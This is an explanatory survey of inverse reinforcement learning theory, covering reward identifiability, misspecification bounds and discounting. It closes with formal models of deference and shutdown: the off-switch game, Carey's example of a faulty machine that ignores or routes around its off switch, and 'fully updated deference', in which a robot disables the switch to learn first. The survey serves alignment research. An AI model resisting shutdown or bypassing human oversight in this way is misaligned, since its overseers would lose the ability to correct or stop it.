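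Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name takes only a few bits, but it leaves close variants such as the mixture above. The assumptions must also include that people mostly pursue what they want, which fixes the sign of the reward, and they must distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes. For example, paying more because of a social security number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not. People often agree when they judge one another's behaviour like this. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions.

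The problem becomes more serious when a machine can change the person, as in Armstrong's heroin example. In one compatible pair, she is rational throughout and wants heroin once she has taken it. In another, her reward function never changed and the machine has overridden it. Both pairs predict everything she would do, with or without the drug.

### Building the assumptions in by hand

Designers can model specific biases explicitly and infer them together with the reward function, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from her movements through a simple grid world, with a model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The algorithm's inferences were similar in kind to those of human judges. It attributed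 odd choices to false beliefs or strong temptation, where a noise model would have treated them as random. Even so, a few actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences.

The theorem does not apply to their learner because its designers restricted the planners it considers, so an anti-rational person is not among its hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues use a different restriction in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They model people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again, so a failed attempt can still be evidence of the goal. The agreement with human judges suggests that restrictions like these capture some of what people assume about one another, at least in small worlds.

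A hand-written list may omit a bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests replacing the list with a principle, resource rationality, which says that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Habits, for example, reduce the need to plan. The paper suggests that this principle may avoid the Armstrong–Mindermann problem. It does give a reason to reject the anti-rational planner, since carefully finding the worst action doesn't save any thought. But it doesn't exclude the fully rational pair, whose planner uses very little thought because it looks one step ahead and never makes a mistake. To exclude that pair, the designer must also restrict the reward function, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features. This restriction is also a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

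Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Skalse and Abate think that nobody will realistically produce an error-free model of human behaviour (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

### Looking inside the person

If behaviour isn't enough, the machine might examine how the person produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The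 two reward functions are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

If Alice were a program, we could read her code to find out what she wants. A money-seeking Alice would compute her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while a flattering Alice would compute it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. The variables in a brain are not labelled, and deciding what a pattern of neural activity represents requires further assumptions. If Alice is human, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people behave.

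### What stays open when the human model is right

Even if the designer has the human model exactly right, different reward functions can still lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which changes to a reward function would be undetectable even with unlimited data. They let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the state, the action and the next state.

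- **Potential shaping** picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a person could get 4.5 for entering the kitchen, −0.5 for each further step there and −5 for leaving, and every visit would add up to zero.
- **Redistribution over successor states** changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average. If it rains half the time and she can't tell beforehand, someone who gets 1 from a walk in any weather behaves like someone who gets 2 in sunshine and 0 in rain.
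- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A perfectly rational person acts the same way if everything matters twice as much to her.

The table shows what could not be determined even with unlimited data of various kinds. It omits the rewards of events that can never happen, since no data can reveal them.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
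| Boltzmann or causal entropy behaviour, with $\beta$ known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length, with $\beta$ known | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of the same clips | At least scaling, and in some environments more |

In the last two rows, the person who makes mistakes reveals more than the person who never errs. How often she picks the better clip depends on how much better it is, so her answers reveal the size of the difference. Someone who never errs reveals only the order, because she picks the better clip every time. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the mistakes have some other cause, such as tiredness, the learner will still treat them as measurements of how much the person cares.

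Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because potential shaping and scaling don't change which policy is best. Redistribution doesn't either as long as the odds of each result stay the same, but it can if they change. Suppose the walker moves to a city where it rains nine days in ten. A walk is still worth 1 on average under the first reward function, but only 0.2 under the other. If staying at home is worth 0.5, a machine using the first function will suggest a walk and a machine using the other won't. Skalse and colleagues prove that in the new environment, wherever the odds have changed, the average reward under the learned function could be any number. They see this as a problem for robots that learn in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world.

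Data from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. If the machine observes the walker in both cities, it has two averages from which to work out two unknown values. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the machine has complete data on what she would do in every city.

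## Theorems on how much error a wrong human model causes

Armstrong and Mindermann's machine allows for every possible planner, but most reward learners use a single human model, which is bound to be wrong in places. In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the model can be before the machine learns the wrong reward function.

### When a wrong model does no harm

They treat a human model as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's real behaviour follows some other function $g$, so if her true reward function is $R^*$, the machine observes $g(R^*)$. It assumes $f$, and with unlimited data it settles on a reward function $R_h$ that explains what it sees:

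$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

In the doughnut example, $f$ is the unbiased chooser and $g$ is the person who underweights later costs. The true value is −1, and a machine that can consider any value settles on +0.4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states more generally that the reward a wrong model implies is still well defined but may differ from the person's own.

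Sometimes no available reward function fits the observed behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then searched for the rewards, discount rate, $\beta$ and rate of random choices that made those drives most probable. Even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour. A designer who sees such a poor fit at least knows that something is wrong. Skalse and Abate study the cases where the designer has no such sign, by requiring that $f$ can reproduce any behaviour that $g$ produces.

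They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$ whatever $R^*$ happens to be. "Equivalent" can mean two things:

- **Same optimal policies.** A machine that finds the best policy for $R_h$ has then also found the best policy for the person.
- **Same ranking of all policies.** This is a stronger condition, and it matters when the machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. It holds exactly when the two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

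The definition also requires $f$ to give an equivalent reward function when $f$ is correct. Without this requirement, a model that can give a non-equivalent reward function for some behaviour could still satisfy the definition, because $g$ never produces that behaviour.

One lemma does most of the work. If $f$ meets this last requirement, then it is robust to a different model $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every } R,$$

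where $t$ replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. So an error in the human model is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for somebody else with equivalent preferences. Any room for error has to come from details of behaviour that depend on the reward function but don't matter for the machine's purpose.

### Which people each model gets right

The **optimality** model, which assumes that the person always acts optimally, is not robust to any misspecification. The machine assumes the actions she takes are the best ones, so if they differ at all from the best ones, it infers different optimal policies. For example, someone who tries every action now and then will appear not to care which one she takes. Even when the model is correct, her behavior doesn't determine how she ranks the policies that are not optimal.

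The **Boltzmann** model does much better on optimal policies. It gets them right for anyone who takes the best actions most often:

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{in every state } s$$

The person must also take every action with some positive probability, though Skalse and Abate think most reasonable algorithms could do without this. How she distributes her mistakes makes no difference. The owner who cares about her rug goes around it only 60 per cent of the time, and a robot with two fixed hypotheses eventually concluded that she didn't care. A robot that can consider any value for the detour infers 0.41 instead of the true value of 2, but the sign is right, so it goes around. The doughnut eater fails the condition because she usually eats, although declining is best for her.

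The full ranking is much harder to get right. Suppose the owner can go around the rug (worth 2), through the kitchen (worth 1) or across the rug (worth 0). She takes the best route 60 per cent of the time, but out of habit she crosses the rug 30 per cent of the time and uses the kitchen only 10 per cent. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that going around is best, but it also infers that crossing the rug is better than the kitchen by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If a chair blocks the way around, the robot will therefore cross the rug. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model gets the ranking right only for people who are Boltzmann-rational, with any value of $\beta$. Ordering the three routes correctly would not be enough, because policies can also mix routes, and the ranking of mixtures depends on the sizes of the gaps between the routes' values.

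A learner that assumes **maximum causal entropy** gets the full ranking right for people who maximise causal entropy with any weight $\alpha$, and for nobody else. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the people for whom it gets the optimal policies right. They also point out that people who maximise causal entropy may usually take an action that isn't best, which is a problem for a Boltzmann learner. In the earlier example, one door leads to a single exit and the other to two exits worth 1 each. If the single exit is now worth 1.3, the first door is better. But with $\beta = 1$ the soft value of the second is still 1.69, so a person who maximises causal entropy takes it 60 per cent of the time, and a Boltzmann learner infers that the second door is better. So a learner that assumes one of these two models can get the optimal policy wrong for a person who follows the other.

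| Learner's human model | Optimal policies are right if the person… | Full ranking is right if the person… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | is exactly optimal | (no guarantee, even then) |
| Boltzmann | takes the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | maximises causal entropy, with any $\alpha$ |

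A wrong $\beta$ does so little harm because rescaling the rewards can cancel it. For the entropy model, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds how far the person falls short of what the learner would expect of someone with her true rewards. If the learner assumes $\beta$ and the person's value is $\beta_{\text{true}}$, the bound is proportional to $(\beta_{\text{true}}/\beta - 1)^2$, so it is a hundred times smaller when $\beta_{\text{true}}$ is 10 per cent above $\beta$ than when it is twice $\beta$. All this assumes that the learner considers the rescaled reward function, which the robot with two hypotheses about the rug did not.

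In the table, "best" means best under the discount rate and transition function the learner assumes. If either is wrong, none of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policies. The proof covers any human model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping (for the discount rate) or redistribution (for the dynamics). This probably includes most models anyone would propose. Skalse and Abate found the discount rate result surprising because designers tend to pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. Estimates of how fast people discount the future also vary widely.

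### Measuring how wrong a reward function is

These results require exact equivalence, so a learned reward function that is slightly off fails the test just as a reversed one does. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that a nearly correct discount rate would "presumably" lead to similar optimal policies, but they left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to it with a way to measure the size of the error.

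Skalse and Abate object to the more optimistic bound of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan partly because it uses the Euclidean distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers. That distance can be large even when both functions lead to the same decisions, as when one is the other multiplied by a thousand. It can also be very small when they lead to opposite decisions, as when one person prefers the detour by 0.01 and another prefers crossing by 0.01.

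They use the STARC distance instead (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which comes from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. It takes three steps:

1. Consider all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and redistribution, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that scaling no longer matters. Call the result $s(R)$. If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
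3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

The distance is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. It is 0.5 when one reward function gives every policy the same value and the other does not. Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a right angle between two reward functions gives a distance of 0.71 and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions.

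In a single choice, step 1 subtracts the average. The true values of the three routes, 2, 1 and 0, become 1, 0 and −1. The values that the Boltzmann learner infers from the owner's habits become 0.83, −0.96 and 0.14. After scaling, the distance between the two sets is 0.56, even though the robot has identified the best route. With only two options, the distance depends only on whether the inferred preference has the right sign. It is 0 for the owner who goes around her rug 60 per cent of the time and 1 for the doughnut eater.

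The main argument for STARC is its connection to regret. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$, and suppose that a machine moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high. Then for some constant $U$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

The left side is the loss under $R_1$ from the move. A lower bound of the same form holds for the worst such move, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, which was the most widely used measure when Skalse and Abate wrote, does not have them. Redistribution alone can bring the EPIC distance between two reward functions arbitrarily close to 1, even though they rank all policies the same way.

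### Small differences in behaviour

Suppose the human model is nearly right, so the person's policy is always within a small distance $\delta$ of the one the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward function is then guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one only if the model maps any two reward functions more than $\varepsilon$ apart to policies more than $\delta$ apart. They also prove that no continuous human model does this, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0. The Boltzmann and causal entropy models are both continuous, so neither provides this guarantee.

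This happens because people with weak preferences behave almost alike, even when they prefer opposite options. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers the detour by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers crossing by 0.01 takes the detour 49.75 per cent of the time. Their reward functions are at distance 1, but their probabilities of taking the detour differ by only half a percentage point, so sampling error could easily make them hard to tell apart.

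Skalse and Abate grant that this isn't very worrying by itself, since few people have only such faint preferences. But requiring the reward function to have a certain length doesn't solve the problem, because a long reward function can still express almost no preference if nearly all of it is potential shaping that cancels out.

A minimum on the strength of the preferences themselves does help. If the designer knows that a preference between two routes always shows up as at least a 60–40 split, an error of less than 10 percentage points can't reverse it. More generally, if the length of $c(R)$ lies between two positive limits, the Boltzmann model gives distant reward functions policies that differ by at least some fixed amount. This is because the model is continuous, it never gives two different $c(R)$ the same policy, and the set of possible $c(R)$ is closed and bounded. How much error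 in behaviour the designer can tolerate depends on the limits. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about weak preferences, including those in a reward function that contains large numbers.

### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the learner's discount rate and the person's, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. They explain this in an appendix with a three-state example. The agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one. Potential shaping can add $\gamma x$ to the reward for the step into the middle state and subtract $x$ from the reward for the step out of it, which makes no difference to an agent who discounts at $\gamma$. For an agent with another rate $\gamma'$, the value of the indirect route changes by $(\gamma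 - \gamma')\,x$, and $x$ can be as large as we like.

For example, suppose a woman can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or go by way of a bakery. She discounts at 0.95 per step, and the machine assumes 0.94. The table shows three reward functions and the value of the bakery route at each rate.

| | Step to the bakery | Step from the bakery to home | Value at 0.95 | Value at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
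| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −189 | 200 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 189 | −200 | −1 | 1 |

With $\beta = 1$, she goes by way of the bakery 73 per cent of the time whether her reward function is A or B. The machine computes values with a discount rate of 0.94, so A and C both fit her observed behaviour. If her true reward function is A and the machine infers C, the two are opposites at her own discount rate. If it is B and the machine infers A, the two are opposites at the machine's rate, and the distance is 1 in both cases.

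The errors can cancel when a Boltzmann learner uses the same wrong rate to infer rewards and to plan in the same environment. For example, a learner that infers C at 0.94 and plans at 0.94 will recommend the bakery, which is right for her. Such a learner always recommends what the person does most often, which is best by her own discounting if she is Boltzmann-rational. But if somebody corrects the rate to 0.95 and keeps the learned rewards, the machine steers her away from the bakery. The errors may also fail to cancel in a new environment, which is where a learned reward function was meant to be more useful than a copied policy.

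The result for the transition function has the same form: if the learner is wrong about the dynamics of even one action in one state, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with two versions of a grid, one slippery and one with firm footing. On the slippery grid, trying to step right moves a person right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any movement with a rightward part and −1 for any with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to step right on the slippery grid is worth 1 on average under both, so people with these reward functions behave identically there. On the firm grid, the first person wants to go right and the second wants to go left.

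The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour but are almost 1 apart by the measure in use, any inferred reward function is at least about 0.5 from one of them. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, because the behaviour doesn't show which of the two is correct.

### How much weight a worst case deserves

These are worst-case theorems, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The bad pairs in the bakery example are strange, because reversing a preference worth 1 when the rates differ by 0.01 requires one of the reward functions to have a step worth more than 100 in one direction, with the other step almost cancelling it. If the rates differ by 0.001, the step must be worth more than 1,000. The theorem holds however close the rates are because it allows rewards of any size.

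A designer who can rule out such large rewards is much better off. If every step must be worth between -50 and 50, the machine still infers some wrong numbers, but at either rate it values the bakery route at between 0.5 and 1.5, when the true value is 1. The limit has to be correct, though, because if the walk from the bakery is worth 200 to her, the limit removes the true reward function from the prior's support.

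Skalse and Abate also say that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one stays in the set. In a trivial example from their 2023 paper, only one transition in the environment carries any reward, so the optimal policies are the same even if the discount rate is wrong. Restrictions also do little to widen the range of people whom a model gets right, because the person still has to behave like someone from the original list on the smaller set of reward functions.

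A prior can also give a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the designer can name a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability $1 - \delta$, and the machine picks from that set whenever one of its members fits the data. If the human model is robust within the set, the learned reward function will be close to the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The set might consist of reward functions with low complexity. Skalse and Abate did not work out any particular case, so it remains unknown how often a plausible prior would avoid the bad pairs.

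Other assumptions make the theorems optimistic. The machine has unlimited data and fits the behaviour perfectly, and the environment has finitely many states and actions. The policy is also fixed, which leaves out people whose habits change. Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should use IRL cautiously, examine the reward functions it produces, and combine it with other sources of data. This advice seems right, but the theorems only limit what anyone can guarantee. They don't establish how large the error is likely to be for a typical person and a sensible prior.

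### People who do not discount exponentially

Using the wrong discount rate is a milder error than using the wrong kind of discounting. All three standard models use exponential discounting, with weights of $\gamma^t$, but behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what behaviour can reveal about people who discount this way.

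Their example is a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting avoids reversals like this. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of people:

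- A **resolute** person sticks to her first plan, so she buys the membership and exercises.
- A **naive** person doesn't foresee the change, so she buys the membership and goes home.
- A **sophisticated** person foresees it and never buys the membership.

Each kind of discounting has its own version of the Boltzmann formula. The results are about identifiability, so they assume that the learner's human model is exactly right, including the discounting. Skalse and Abate leave for future work what a learner infers when it assumes the wrong kind of discounting.

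Even with the right model, the learned reward function is reliable only for predicting someone who discounts in the same way. We might want to use it to plan for the person with exponential discounting at rate $\gamma$, which would protect her from her own reversals. But for every reward function she might have, there is another that produces the same behaviour and has different optimal policies at that rate. This holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless $\gamma$ equals the weight she gives to a reward one step away. That weight is 0.5 when $k = 1$, but even at $\gamma = 0.5$ the problem arises in some environments.

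The gym example shows how this can happen. The table compares the original person with a second person who likes signing up for things, mildly dislikes exercise and benefits little from it. Both are naive, with $k = 1$.

| Rewards for buying, exercising and the benefits | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, at the gym | Value of exercising with exponential discounting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
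| −1, −16, 30 | 1 | −1 | 11 |
| 1, −2, 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The two people buy memberships equally often and skip the gym equally often. By the steadier standard in the last column, the first should exercise and the second should go home. Even a machine given their exact discounting can't infer from their behaviour which one to encourage to exercise.

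## Mathematical models of deference and shutdown under a wrong prior

A wrong reward function does less harm if the person can stop the machine from acting on it. A machine that is sure of its reward has a reason to prevent this, because it gets no reward once it is off. A machine that is unsure of its reward may accept correction, because the correction carries information about what the person wants. It provably does so when it has the right prior and the person never errs.

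### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, which yields $U$.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
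- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to $U = 10$ and 0.1 to $U = -20$. Acting at once has an expected value of $9 - 2 = 7$. If the person never errs, she stops the action exactly when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average.

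If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.9\,(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.1\,e \times 20 \;=\; 9 - 11e$$

The expected value of waiting is 7.35 if she errs 15 per cent of the time and 6.8 if she errs 20 per cent of the time, so the robot waits in the first case and bypasses her in the second. The difference depends on how much the robot would learn from her reaching for the switch. With a 15 per cent error rate, this raises the probability of −20 from 10 to 39 per cent. The action then has an expected value of −1.6, so the robot is better off stopping. With a 20 per cent error rate, the probability rises only to 31 per cent, and the action still has an expected value of 0.8.

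How much error the robot tolerates depends on its prior:

| Prior probability of −20 | Value of acting at once | Robot waits if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 18% of the time |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2% of the time |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.2% of the time |
| 0 | 10 | never errs |

In the last row, the robot treats every attempt to stop it as a mistake. It values waiting at $10(1-e)$, which is less than the 10 it expects from acting whenever the human is fallible, so it acts even if the action is really worth −20.

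An error in the human model can have the same effect. If the person never errs but the robot assumes that she errs 20 per cent of the time, it acts at once and gives up the 2 points that waiting would have gained. If the robot assumes that the switch is triggered at random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

For a robot whose belief about $U$ is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting over the next best option:

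$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her permission follows the value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, which match the two-outcome example, waiting for an infallible person is worth 1.1 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 3, it is worth only 0.01 more, so acting would be better if the person were even slightly fallible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

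Designers can make the robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game assumes that asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example, an infallible person's answer is worth 2, so if asking her reduces the payoff by more than that, the robot acts without her.

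### Missing and superfluous features

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief as given, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) the robot forms its belief from a person's orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what it estimates is best for her. If its model is right and it acts on the posterior mean, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, though it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

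A missing feature can make the robot disobey from the start. Suppose it can carry the cup by routes that take one, two or three minutes, and time is its only feature. The owner orders the two-minute route because the shortest one passes the nursery. The robot will consider the one-minute route best if it thinks she dislikes delay, and the three-minute route best if it thinks she likes delay. No weight on time makes the two-minute route the best choice, so the robot ignores the order. A second feature for noise near the nursery would let the robot explain the order and follow it.

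Milli and colleagues simulated robots with missing or extra features in their preference models, using ten actions and ten features that mattered. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its owner could be worse off than with a robot that obeyed blindly. Extra features made the robot more obedient because they gave it more ways to explain an order, and it still eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. Hadfield-Menell states in his dissertation that a robot with an incomplete preference model continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

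Errors about the person's reliability $\beta$ matter less, at least for a robot that plans with the single best-fitting set of weights, since rescaling the weights again cancels the error. They do affect a robot that uses the posterior mean, because $\beta$ determines how much her orders count against the prior. The robot that uses the best-fitting weights also follows her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would.

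Milli and colleagues use that property to test for a wrong model:

1. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten rounds in the simulation.
2. For each of these orders, it checks whether a best-fitting robot that had seen only that order would have followed it.
3. If the answer is almost always yes, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

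When features were missing, a robot with this test did better than one without it, and when none were missing it did just as well. The two-minute order would fail the test. But if both shorter routes pass the nursery, the owner will always order the three-minute one, and a robot with only the time feature can explain every order by inferring that she likes delay. That robot passes the test and then does everything else slowly.

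### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake that the machine doesn't know about. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the basic assistance game.) The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if it is harmless and −50 if it is harmful. The risky action is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and only the person knows which it is. In one case out of ten, the programmers get a sign wrong, so the machine scores the harmful action as +54.

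The faulty machine's hypotheses are that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person recommends. The true value of −50 isn't among its hypotheses, so her recommendations can only shift probability between 2 and 54. The fault and the harm coincide 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible recommendations, the person ends up with about −1.05.

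Adding an off switch does not help by itself. The table lists a series of designs from Carey. The small losses and gains in the last two rows come from the published version (Carey, 2018).

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides for itself whether to obey the switch | Ignores the switch | No |
| Hard-coded to obey the switch | Shuts down when told | Yes, 0.9 on average |
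| Hard-coded, but another route avoids the switch | Takes the other route | No |
| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a correct machine | No, the result is 0 |
| Shutdown pays what the machine expected from continuing, and the other route costs 0.01 | Accepts shutdown | Yes |
| As above, but the other route earns 0.01 | Takes the other route | No |

In the third row, the machine avoids the switch because its human model allows for mistakes, including someone pressing the switch by accident. The last two rows use utility indifference, which is meant to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. A difference of 0.02 determines whether it works, and Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the switch is as likely as a small loss, since the machine might find another use for the switch's parts.

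Carey argues that wrong priors and wrong discount rates can cause similar failures. He also describes an error that the test by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. The person always chooses the good one, so the machine predicts her choices perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad one every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the machine ignores the off switch.

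Carey argues that an off switch should not depend on a correct prior, reward function and list of actions all at once, because people need it when the other safeguards have failed. He proposes a small shutdown module whose code programmers can verify. The machine should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module and a small incentive to keep it, even when the rest of the design contains errors. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't construct one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported his work, likewise concludes in *New paper* that a learned utility function still needs further safeguards.

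### Fully updated deference

Carey's machine has a bug, but a separate objection applies to machines that work as designed. The LessWrong post *updated deference* explains that people might tell an uncertain machine to accept shutdown because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the machine may do even better by observing them to learn what they know. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, it has no reason to defer.

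Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this, noting that the person's use of the switch is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the earlier example, suppose that watching the person for a week would reveal the true value but reduce utility by 1. Disabling the switch and watching is then worth $9 - 1 = 8$, more than the 7.35 from deferring to someone who errs 15 per cent of the time.

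Uncertainty also has to be about the right question if it is to make a machine defer to people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and the Berkeley centre CHAI, gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about that, but it is certain that it should make paperclips and has no reason to ask whether it should.

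One reply is that a machine that has learned what people want should stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has learned what it is supposed to do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A related reply is that a machine that asks for approval only when it is unsure is more useful than one that always defers, because nobody wants an assistant that asks before every minor action.

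Both replies assume that the machine becomes certain only when it is right, but a wrong human model can make it certain when it is wrong. After 100 observations, the learner in the doughnut example reached odds of 370 million to one in favor of the wrong reward function. If it then had to decide whether to buy doughnuts, with 1 to gain or lose, it would wait for permission only from someone who errs less than about once in 370 million decisions.

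Defenders of assistance games therefore also suggest priors that rule nothing out, so that enough evidence can always change the robot's beliefs. This would prevent the failure in the last row of the off-switch table, but not those in the rows above it, where a low prior on −20 is enough to make the robot ignore anyone who errs more than occasionally. Carey adds that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. The prior would also have to include hypotheses in which the person's objections are a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't refute these. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly calls the premise that human signals are informative an engineering commitment, because that premise depends on normative assumptions.

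The objection that uncertainty about reward is no substitute for an off switch seems right. It is weaker against using uncertainty while the machine is still learning, when, under the theorem, the machine has a real reason to ask. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that machines will usually have settled goals in practice, though it acknowledges rival views, including Christiano's, that rewarding deference in training could make it stable.

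### When the machine has private information

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a correct prior, a perfectly rational person and a shared reward. The machine can still have a reason to bypass her.

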